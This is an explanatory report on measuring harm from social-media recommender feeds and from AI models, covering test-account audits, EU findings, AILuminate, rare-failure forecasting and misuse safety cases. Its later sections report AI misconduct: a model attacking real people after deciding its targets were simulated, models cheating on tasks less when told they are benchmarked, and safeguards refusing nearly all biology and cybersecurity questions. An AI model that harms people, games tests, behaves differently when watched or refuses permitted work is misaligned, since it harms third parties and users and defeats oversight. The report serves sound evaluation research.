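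Ratios are also very uncertain when the baseline share is small. If each account in the example watched 200 videos, one feed would show 12 videos about self-harm and the other would show 1, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 91. With 5,000 videos on each side, it would run from about 8 to 18. Even that interval is too narrow if all the videos came from a single pair of accounts, because each recommendation influences the next. Thirty accounts therefore give a more reliable estimate than one account that watches for thirty times as long.

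The details of a test-account experiment are easily lost when others cite it. *TikTok’s addictive design found to likely breach the Digital Services Act*, by the children's rights group 5Rights, claims that a child who once engaged with suicide content will get 12 times more of it than a user who has not. The figure appears to come from *Deadly by Design*, a 2022 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers ran eight accounts as 13-year-olds in four countries for 30 minutes each, and all eight paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. The four accounts with "loseweight" in their usernames received 12 times as many videos about suicide and self-harm as the others. The study therefore compared accounts with different usernames, not children who had and hadn't engaged with suicide content, and it had only four accounts in each group.

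### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

Amnesty International and its partners ran a larger test for the 2023 report *Driven into Darkness*, setting up more than 30 automated accounts as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. Some accounts rewatched videos about mental health, and others showed no interest in the subject. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos recommended to the first group were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume recommended to the second group.

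Recommendations changed faster on accounts that researchers operated by hand. After three to 20 minutes, more than half concerned mental health struggles. In October 2025 Amnesty published a small follow-up in France using three accounts, also operated by hand. Videos expressing suicidal thoughts appeared on two of them within 45 minutes.

These tests are good evidence that TikTok's feed can quickly turn a slight interest in sad content into a steady supply of it. They don't show how many real teenagers this happens to. "Potentially harmful" is also a broad category, and some of the videos in it might comfort a lonely viewer who saw only one or two.

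### Re-ranking the feeds of real people

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 volunteers who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent the posts in each volunteer's feed to a language model, which checked them for hostility to political opponents and for antidemocratic attitudes. The extension then moved such posts down for some volunteers and up for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. The researchers measured how the volunteers felt.

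After ten days, volunteers who had seen fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, while those who had seen more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in the US population. Volunteers who saw more of the hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness during the experiment.

Two points is a small difference for any one person. But because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, the ranking must have caused it, which no count of hostile posts could establish. The researchers also didn't need X's help. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last for a year, or whether ranking has similar effects on a 14-year-old's body image. Researchers could ethically test the second question by reducing harmful material, but it would be unethical to move self-harm videos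 up a child's feed.

### TikTok's own experiments

TikTok tested a prompt that appears after a teenager has spent 60 minutes on the app in a day. The results became public through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. Teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day before the prompt to about 107 with it, according to Michigan Public (2024). In the same documents, a project manager said of the tool, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

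TikTok later made this limit the default for teenagers, which avoids the low adoption of optional tools but does little good if most of them tap past the prompt.

The average could hide a benefit for a few. If one teenager in 20 cut their use by 30 minutes and the rest ignored the prompt, the average would also fall by 1.5 minutes. A school holiday during the test might also have raised use and concealed part of the effect in a before-and-after comparison. A random control group would account for the holiday's effect, and a breakdown by level of use would show whether the heaviest users benefited.

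TikTok did use a random control group for a more important safeguard. In December 2021 it announced tests of ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful if watched repeatedly. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reports that TikTok switched the safeguard off for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people. The group included minors, among them a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide within a month of being selected.

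A letter published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) cites TikTok's internal review of the 7,563 videos a user watched in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. Themes such as sadness or personal struggles appeared in 73% of them, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. If TikTok had removed every rule-breaking video, about 70% of the rest would still have had these themes, even if all the removed videos had them too. Perfect moderation would therefore have left most of the problem, which was the repetition of these themes.

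We can't tell from his death whether the safeguard would have protected him, but the full experiment could show whether it made such sequences rarer. With a control group of 15 million, it might also have detected changes in uncommon outcomes. The senators asked for those results in August 2026. They accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but objected that TikTok had included children and seemed preoccupied with engagement. According to Carville, the internal document described "a delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users. TikTok responded that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users".

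A control group is often the only way to learn whether a safeguard works. But a medical trial with children would normally need parental consent, and an independent board would watch for harm and could stop the trial early. TikTok could also have given the safeguard to everyone it had identified as watching a lot of sad content, and tested it only on the rest.

TikTok's EU risk assessment covers the same kind of safeguard under the name "dispersion". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok justifies its "Medium" residual risk rating partly by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether users still get five videos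 in a row on the same theme. The share of viewing sessions in which this happens, with dispersion on and off, would be far better evidence.

### Testing Instagram's safety tools

Testing features that are supposed to work every time requires much less statistical analysis. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) is a review of Instagram's protections for teenagers by Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, with academic researchers and child-safety groups including the Molly Rose Foundation. They identified 53 safety tools that Meta had announced and tried 47 of them using teen and adult test accounts.

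| Result | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as Meta described | 8 | 17% |

In one test, adults could message teenagers who did not follow them, which Meta's settings should have prevented. Meta fixed the gap after the tests. A single successful attempt is enough to expose a gap like this. The tester doesn't have to behave like an ordinary user, because an adult who wants to contact children will also look for the gap.

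The overall score is harder to interpret because it gives a block on messages from strangers the same weight as a reminder to take a break. A failure rate of 64% therefore doesn't mean that Instagram prevents only a third of the harm. Some tools may also be partly effective. A comment filter that misses one insult might still catch nine others, and a tester would need to try many insults to find out.

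Meta replied that the review "repeatedly misrepresents" its efforts and misstates how the tools work. It also said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. These are the right outcomes to measure, and they could improve even if many individual tools failed. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing the size of each reduction and explaining which teenagers it compared.

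### The European Commission's findings

In 2026, the European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about how feeds work. The first, on 6 February, criticised TikTok's "addictive design". *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made similar findings about Meta on 10 July. On 6 November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* addressed "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends ever more of the same kind of video.

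| | TikTok, February | Instagram and Facebook, July | TikTok, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features named | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommender | The same four | The "For You" recommender, especially its use of viewing time |
| Evidence cited | Risk assessments, internal data and documents, answers to information requests, published research, expert interviews | The same five kinds | Internal documents and data, the Commission's own tests, analysis of about 20,000 videos |
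| What the company overlooked | Minors' use at night; how often users open the app | Minors' use at night; how formats such as reels and stories could encourage compulsive use | How the algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes |
| Why its safeguards fall short | Time limits are easy to dismiss; parental controls take time and skill | The same; safety tips on a separate page do too little | Similar videos keep coming; "not interested" may not change the feed |
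| Changes requested | Disable features such as infinite scroll over time; effective breaks, including at night; a different recommender | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default; effective breaks; a less engagement-oriented recommender | Rely more on stated preferences; stop using viewing time; clearer controls; regular tests of the algorithm |

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made a final decision in any of these cases. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply, and the European Board for Digital Services gives its view. In July the Commission was also still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

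The February and July announcements list no feature experiments by the Commission itself, although the internal data may include some that the companies ran. Much of the criticism doesn't require experiments, because providers must assess foreseeable risks. The Commission can point to data on night-time use that a company had and ignored, without having to prove that autoplay made a particular child ill.

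Justifying the requested changes takes more evidence, because it means showing that each one would help. The February findings group four features together. If TikTok disabled infinite scroll and use fell, nobody would know whether autoplay mattered too. TikTok could find out by randomly assigning users to have both features, only infinite scroll, only autoplay, or neither. This test would also show whether each feature has more effect when the other is present.

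The November case comes much closer to measuring a design. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". A count of violations would therefore have been zero and missed the alleged harm. Psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design helped analyse the videos. Officials said they had enough information without access to the exact algorithm.

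They also said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Test accounts are well suited to checking such claims. A researcher can let two accounts develop the same narrow feed, tap "not interested" on one of them, and record how many similar videos each receives over the next week. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

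The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but stops outsiders from judging the result. At 500 videos a day, 20,000 videos could come from 40 accounts run for one day each or from one account run for 40 days. The 40 accounts would be much stronger evidence about TikTok's users in general. TikTok can see the case file, so it is better placed than outsiders to find weaknesses in the tests.

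### What the companies and researchers dispute

Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that the company rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". Some lawyers have doubts too. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and says the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

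The companies' best scientific argument is that test accounts do not behave like people. TikTok said the results of *Deadly by Design* did not reflect the "genuine behavior or viewing experiences of real people". A bot that dwells on every sad video follows one interest more consistently than almost any teenager would. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a test of advertising to minors on TikTok, acknowledges this problem in its own design. Its accounts were new and had one interest each, and the main test covered four topics in one location over ten days.

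Platforms may also treat suspected bots differently, so researchers disguise their bots. The accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used residential internet addresses with matching languages and time zones, and the researchers first tested their set-up against bot detectors. Each bot in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) watched about 500 videos a day in sessions of varying length.

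*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies after three years, which took about nine person-months, and found that the situation had changed significantly. It also found that following a creator did not seem to work on TikTok's website, even for genuine accounts. A study that measured the effect of following on the website would therefore have found none, however convincing its bots were and even if following has an effect in the app.

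Records from real users address this objection. Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, collected data on more than a million videos that TikTok had delivered to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without. The people with eating disorders received 4,343% more videos promoting eating disorders, an amplification ratio of about 44. However, they may also watch such videos for longer, so the ratio combines the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the illness. Researchers can separate the two with a test account because they control how long it watches. Together, the two kinds of study make a fairly strong case that the feed narrows in this way for some vulnerable people.

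Test accounts measure exposure rather than injury, and most people who see a sad video are fine afterwards. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian centre for young people with eating disorders, of whom 59% reported that TikTok content had lowered their self-esteem. That is a reason for concern, but patients can't easily tell how they would have felt without the app. To measure injury, researchers need to randomly change real people's feeds and record how they feel or behave afterwards, as in the experiment on X. For self-harm content, the practical way to do this is to give a random group extra protection and compare it with users who keep the current safeguards.

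Experiments on features have produced mixed results so far:

- Schaffner and colleagues turned off autoplay for some of 76 American Netflix users and found that they watched less per day, in shorter sessions. Netflix is not a social network, and the study did not show that the extra viewing had harmed anyone.
- Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of a random group of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent less time on the apps but saw more political and untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not change significantly.
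- Milli and colleagues (2025) tested a change similar to one that the Commission wants from TikTok, by ranking tweets according to what users said they preferred. The resulting feeds contained less angry and hostile material, but possibly more that agreed with the user's own side.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments tested different changes. A chronological feed reorders all posts, so one kind of harmful content can fall while another rises. The experiment on X moved only hostile posts and did find an effect on attitudes. Either change could be described as "less engagement-oriented", so a company should test the specific one it plans to make.

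Short experiments on individual users can also miss effects that build over time or depend on friends. A ten-day experiment can't detect a habit that takes a year to form. If an experiment changes only one teenager's feed, she may keep scrolling because her classmates do. Randomly assigning whole schools or regions to the changed feature for several months would capture more of the effect. Only the platform can do this at scale, so the Commission's request for regular testing could be the most useful item on its list, provided that TikTok has to measure repetition and well-being as well as engagement.

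## Tests of AI models and their safeguards

Chatbots and image generators are quicker to test than recommender feeds, which react to what an account watched yesterday. A tester can send 10,000 requests in a day, grade every answer and report the violation rate. Of the common measures, this rate comes closest to design-level propensity. But a system with no violations in a few thousand requests could still cause a lot of harm among millions of users. The rate for a bare model may also differ greatly from the rate for the product that people use.

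### How a test produces a violation rate

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics, produces AILuminate, a benchmark (standard test) for chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first full version works.

The designers first chose 12 hazards, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate and breaches of privacy. Suppliers then wrote 1,000 requests for each hazard, 12,000 in all. MLCommons keeps this official set secret so that developers can't train their systems on it, and offers a separate practice set of the same size. The requests imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user, neither of them an expert who adapts to the system's answers. One asks plainly for something harmful, and the other knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading reason for asking.

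Each conversation in the MLCommons test consists of one request and one reply. A panel of language models judges whether the reply is violating, and people check a small share of the judgments. MLCommons keeps the panel's exact make-up secret because a developer could otherwise use the panel as a filter and get a perfect score from an imperfect system. Each system receives a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent", and MLCommons reserves "Excellent" for systems with a violation rate below 0.1%.

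AILuminate's grading rules allow a reply to describe a crime but not to help anyone commit it. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, whether or not it is true, so a chatbot could pass after recommending a dangerous dose if it also told the user to consult a doctor. A low violation rate therefore shows that few replies broke the rules, but not necessarily that few were harmful. Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

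All of AILuminate's requests are designed to draw out a bad reply, so a chatbot that refused everything would do very well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a company document about the model and its safety tests, also covers wrongful refusals. It compares how often each model handles harmful requests safely with how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra improved on its predecessors.

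A model can also do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests in which models carried out tasks on a computer as agents. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and borderline security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it refused malicious requests least often. If Anthropic had published only one of these results, readers could have taken the model for the best or the worst of the group, depending on which one.

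### What zero failures leaves open

Suppose a chatbot gives no violating answers to 3,000 test requests. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is still about 5% when *p* is 0.1%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only rates above 0.1%. The general approximation is simple:

95% upper bound on the violation rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without a failure

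| Trials, all clean | Upper bound | Violations it allows in a million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one AILuminate hazard) | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 12,000 (the whole official set) | 0.025% | 250 |

A perfect score on one AILuminate hazard therefore can't show that a system's rate for that hazard is below 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. But the bound accounts only for chance in the selection of test requests, and it assumes that real attempts resemble those requests and that the grader missed nothing.

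Even at a 1% success rate, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI reports a much lower rate for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated test, up from 96.23%. If attacks were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98% at the earlier rate.

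But attempts are often not independent. An average rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of working, or that one request in 100 always works and the others never do. Someone who picks one request at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of success in the first case but only 1% in the second. A tester who sends each request once can't tell these cases apart.

OpenAI avoids the assumption in some of its tests by measuring repeated attempts directly. Automated attackers hold long conversations with the model and adjust to its answers. The model passes a test with a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

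### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A company can't run a billion test requests before each release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from a small test. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the method estimates a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful output on any given try, rather than recording whether it worked once. A request that the model has refused every time so far may still have a small chance of working.

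Most requests have a negligible chance of producing a harmful response, and the few with the highest chance account for much of the risk. The highest probability tends to rise with the number of requests, and the researchers found that it does so fairly regularly. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests.

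In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests, sending each one many times. The riskiest ten each have at least a 0.01% chance of working, and the riskiest one has a 0.1% chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ *p* for the riskiest | Its chance of working |
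|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

If the worst request a developer had seen worked one time in 1,000, the developer would expect a million requests to include one that works about one time in 18.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then compared forecasts from small subsets with the results in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the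 time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

With an error of up to a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a safeguard needs more work, but not to show that a system meets a precise limit. The method still gives early warning of failures that an ordinary test of the same size would probably miss.

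There are also reasons to expect less accurate forecasts in real use. Most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time. The test requests and the "deployment" requests came from the same source, while real attackers change their approach when something fails. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion would require a millionfold extrapolation.

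### From the model to the whole system

OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful and adversarial requests on Astra without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. It ran its tests for users under 18 with the teenage protections switched on, so the two sets of scores in the document measure different things.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A tester who examined only the underlying model would therefore give both products the same violation rate.

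The safeguards also affect how often the system refuses legitimate work. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. When they triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an outside testing company, found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

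These figures are compatible, because most people rarely ask about biology or hacking. An average over all sessions is therefore a poor guide to a biologist's experience. Fable 5.1, released in September, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic said its classifiers would still block some benign uses.

Only a test of the complete system can show its violation rate, because separate tests of the model and the filter don't show how often both fail on the same request. Suppose the model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%. If the two fail independently, the system's violation rate is 0.5%. But a request whose purpose is hard to recognise may get past both, and if the filter missed every request that the model complied with, the rate would be 5%.

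The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published a procedure for such tests. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* amount to five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they fit together.
3. Gather evidence on whether they are good enough.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
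5. Argue whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step matters because a safeguard's score has no clear meaning until the developer has said which kind of user it is worried about. A safeguard that is adequate against a curious teenager may be useless against a skilled criminal.

AISI also measures how long it takes to defeat a safeguard, which a violation rate does not show. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, so a test that recorded only whether the testers eventually succeeded would have shown no difference between the two generations.

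### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Several hours of expert work may or may not be enough to deter somebody. Judging whether it is enough requires a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that its model can't give much help with the harm. Once the model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

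Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through the second kind of argument for an imaginary developer. Some of them work at AISI, and their example follows its principles:

1. The developer chooses a large-scale harm, a route by which someone could cause it, and the most risk it will accept. It argues that its assistant could seriously increase the risk only by helping novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
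2. Experts write a representative set of requests that a novice on this route would need answered.
3. The developer pays a *red team*, a group of people who try to get round the safeguards, to obtain answers. It records how many requests each member gets answered and how long this takes.
4. A separate team measures how much time account bans and identity checks would add.
5. The developer combines these times with estimates of how many people would try and how long they would persist. This gives an estimate of risk.
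6. After release, the red team keeps working. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

Step 5 is the important one. The expected damage per year is:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing time *t*. The assistant's contribution is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant. Safeguards affect *p*(*t*). If getting around them takes 100 days, someone who would have had a certain chance of success after 20 days has that chance only after 120 days.

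Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year make an attempt and 5% of those who persist to the end succeed.

| | Days needed | People who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 2 | 0.1 |
| No assistant | 150 | 1 | 0.05 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. Without safeguards, it would add 2.45 a year. The safeguards help because most people give up, even though everyone who persists eventually gets the answers. A plain violation rate doesn't capture this effect because a request that took a minute to get answered counts the same as one that took a month.

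Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Much of the evidence in their example is "expert assessment". Experts have little data on how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack or how long they would keep trying, and a tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts causes a tenfold error in the estimated risk.

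### What happens when a bypass becomes public

The weakest assumption is probably that attempts are independent and their number stays fixed. Each person needs 100 days to get around the safeguards only if nobody shares a method. If somebody publishes one that works for any request, the 100 days could shrink to almost nothing for everyone at once.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so a one-month response would be fast enough. However, the simulation assumes that publishing the method doesn't change how many people try. That seems unlikely for many kinds of misuse. Requests for sexual images from Grok apparently multiplied because users saw that other people's requests had worked.

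The invented numbers above give a sense of how much this matters. Suppose a bypass becomes public, the developer closes it after 30 days, and the work takes 20 days. Only people who start in the first ten days have time to finish. At 100 attempts a year, that is about 2.7 people. Half of them would persist and 5% of those would succeed, for about 0.07 expected successes. The assistant's added risk for the year would rise from 0.05 to about 0.12.

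If the news made attempts five times as common, the bypass would instead add 0.34, for a total of about 0.39. A developer with a limit of 0.2 would stay within it in the first case but reach nearly double the limit in the second. Both totals leave out people who were already partway through an attempt when the bypass appeared, so the true totals would be higher.

The argument can still hold despite this weakness if the developer assumes a surge in attempts or promises a faster response. If it closed the bypass within 20 days, nobody who started after publication would have time to finish. The developer therefore needs to respond in less time than the harm takes, and it needs evidence that it would notice the bypass.

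The same comparison shows where this kind of safety case doesn't work. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. Undressing a stranger in a photograph takes one successful request and a few seconds. A developer can't respond in that time, so the safeguards have to stop nearly every attempt from the start.

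### Graders, requests and updates

The accuracy of a violation rate depends on the grader. If AILuminate's panel wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, a system with no violations would appear to have 120 in the official set. Before any correction for classifier errors, its measured rate would be ten times the limit for the top grade.

Testers make ordinary mistakes too. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and corrected its results on a health benchmark 19 days later, because it had misconfigured the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists ways a benchmark can mislead people. The list started from problems that the makers of AILuminate's 2024 predecessor had recorded. Those problems could have given users a false sense of safety.

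Unrepresentative requests are harder to fix. AILuminate's first version covers only text, so it cannot test image generators, and it uses single exchanges, so it misses harms that develop over a long conversation. To check that the requests were realistic, 15 volunteers each reviewed 30 to 50 of them, across four languages. That is at most 750 checks, while the English sets alone contain 24,000 requests.

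Real conversations are a better source of test cases, and AI companies have plenty of them. OpenAI built its main tests for Astra from difficult examples of real use of its products. But it selected cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

Selecting requests in this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of requests, but mostly on different ones. If the tester keeps only the requests that the old model failed, the old model will fail nearly all of them and the new one will pass nearly all, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its tests of adversarial requests, where it expected older models to do badly because the requests were designed to defeat them. Half of those requests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had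 not used to train Astra. This guards against a different problem, in which a model does well only because it has learned to recognise familiar attacks.

To turn a failure rate on hard cases into a rate for ordinary use, readers would need to know how common hard cases are. If a model fails on 10% of hard cases, and these make up one conversation in 10,000, they account for one failure in every 100,000 conversations. If they make up one conversation in 100, they account for one failure in every 1,000.

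OpenAI came closer to sampling real work in a test that simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. However, the test measured the agent's own misconduct, and OpenAI's staff are presumably not trying to misuse it. A company could measure misuse by sampling its customers' conversations, as Meta samples views. Few companies seem to publish rates of this kind, perhaps partly because customers would object to strangers reading their conversations.

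Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and changed the safeguards as well as the model. A new version can be less safe in some areas. In multi-turn conversations, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall average could have stayed the same and hidden these changes.

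Comparing a new result with an old published one can be misleading even if the test has the same name. OpenAI advises against such comparisons because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. A fair comparison gives both versions the same requests and uses the same grader.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment evaluation looks for misconduct by the model itself, such as sabotage or deception.

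A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting only cases in which the model's internal activity linked such a suspicion to a concrete choice. It found these in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

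Other evidence suggests that the effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative.

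In a security test that AISI ran in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. In this case, believing that nothing was real seems to have made the model's behaviour worse.

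Tests of misconduct are meant to show what a model does when it believes nobody is checking. If the model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

A misuse test checks whether a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request. The tester can use the exact words that real users have sent, which gives the model much less evidence that it is being tested. If the model still identifies those words as a likely test, it would probably do the same when a real user sends them, so the measured violation rate would still be about right. Account bans and simple filters outside the model don't depend on whether it identifies a test.

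The rate could still be wrong if test requests contain clues that real ones lack, such as unusually tidy wording or an implausible scenario. A model might then refuse more often than it would in real use, or comply because nobody appears to be at risk. The 96% figure doesn't show how large this error is or whether it makes the rate too high or too low, and it doesn't mean that 96% of misuse tests are invalid.

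Models' ability to recognise tests weakens one step in the safety case. Clymer and colleagues assumed that the model would behave in the red team's tests as it does in real use. They dismissed the worry that a model might fake good behaviour because models in 2025 did not seem able to do it reliably, and because a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm. The first reason is less convincing for the models of late 2026, but the second doesn't depend on whether a model can recognise a test.

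Testers can measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects misuse by sending the same requests with and without signs of a test, as peralice did for cheating. They would need about 3,800 requests in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 2% and 3%. The total, about 7,600, is fewer than AILuminate already sends.

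## The Grok image-editing case

Grok's image editing on X makes it possible to compare these measures on one system. Several groups counted or sampled the pictures it produced within days, some checked again after X added restrictions, and X had already published risk assessments of its platform.

### What happened

X has offered Grok on its platform since 2024, including for generating images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would edit images publicly on X to remove women's clothes (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website. Requests on X for Grok to undress people grew throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics.

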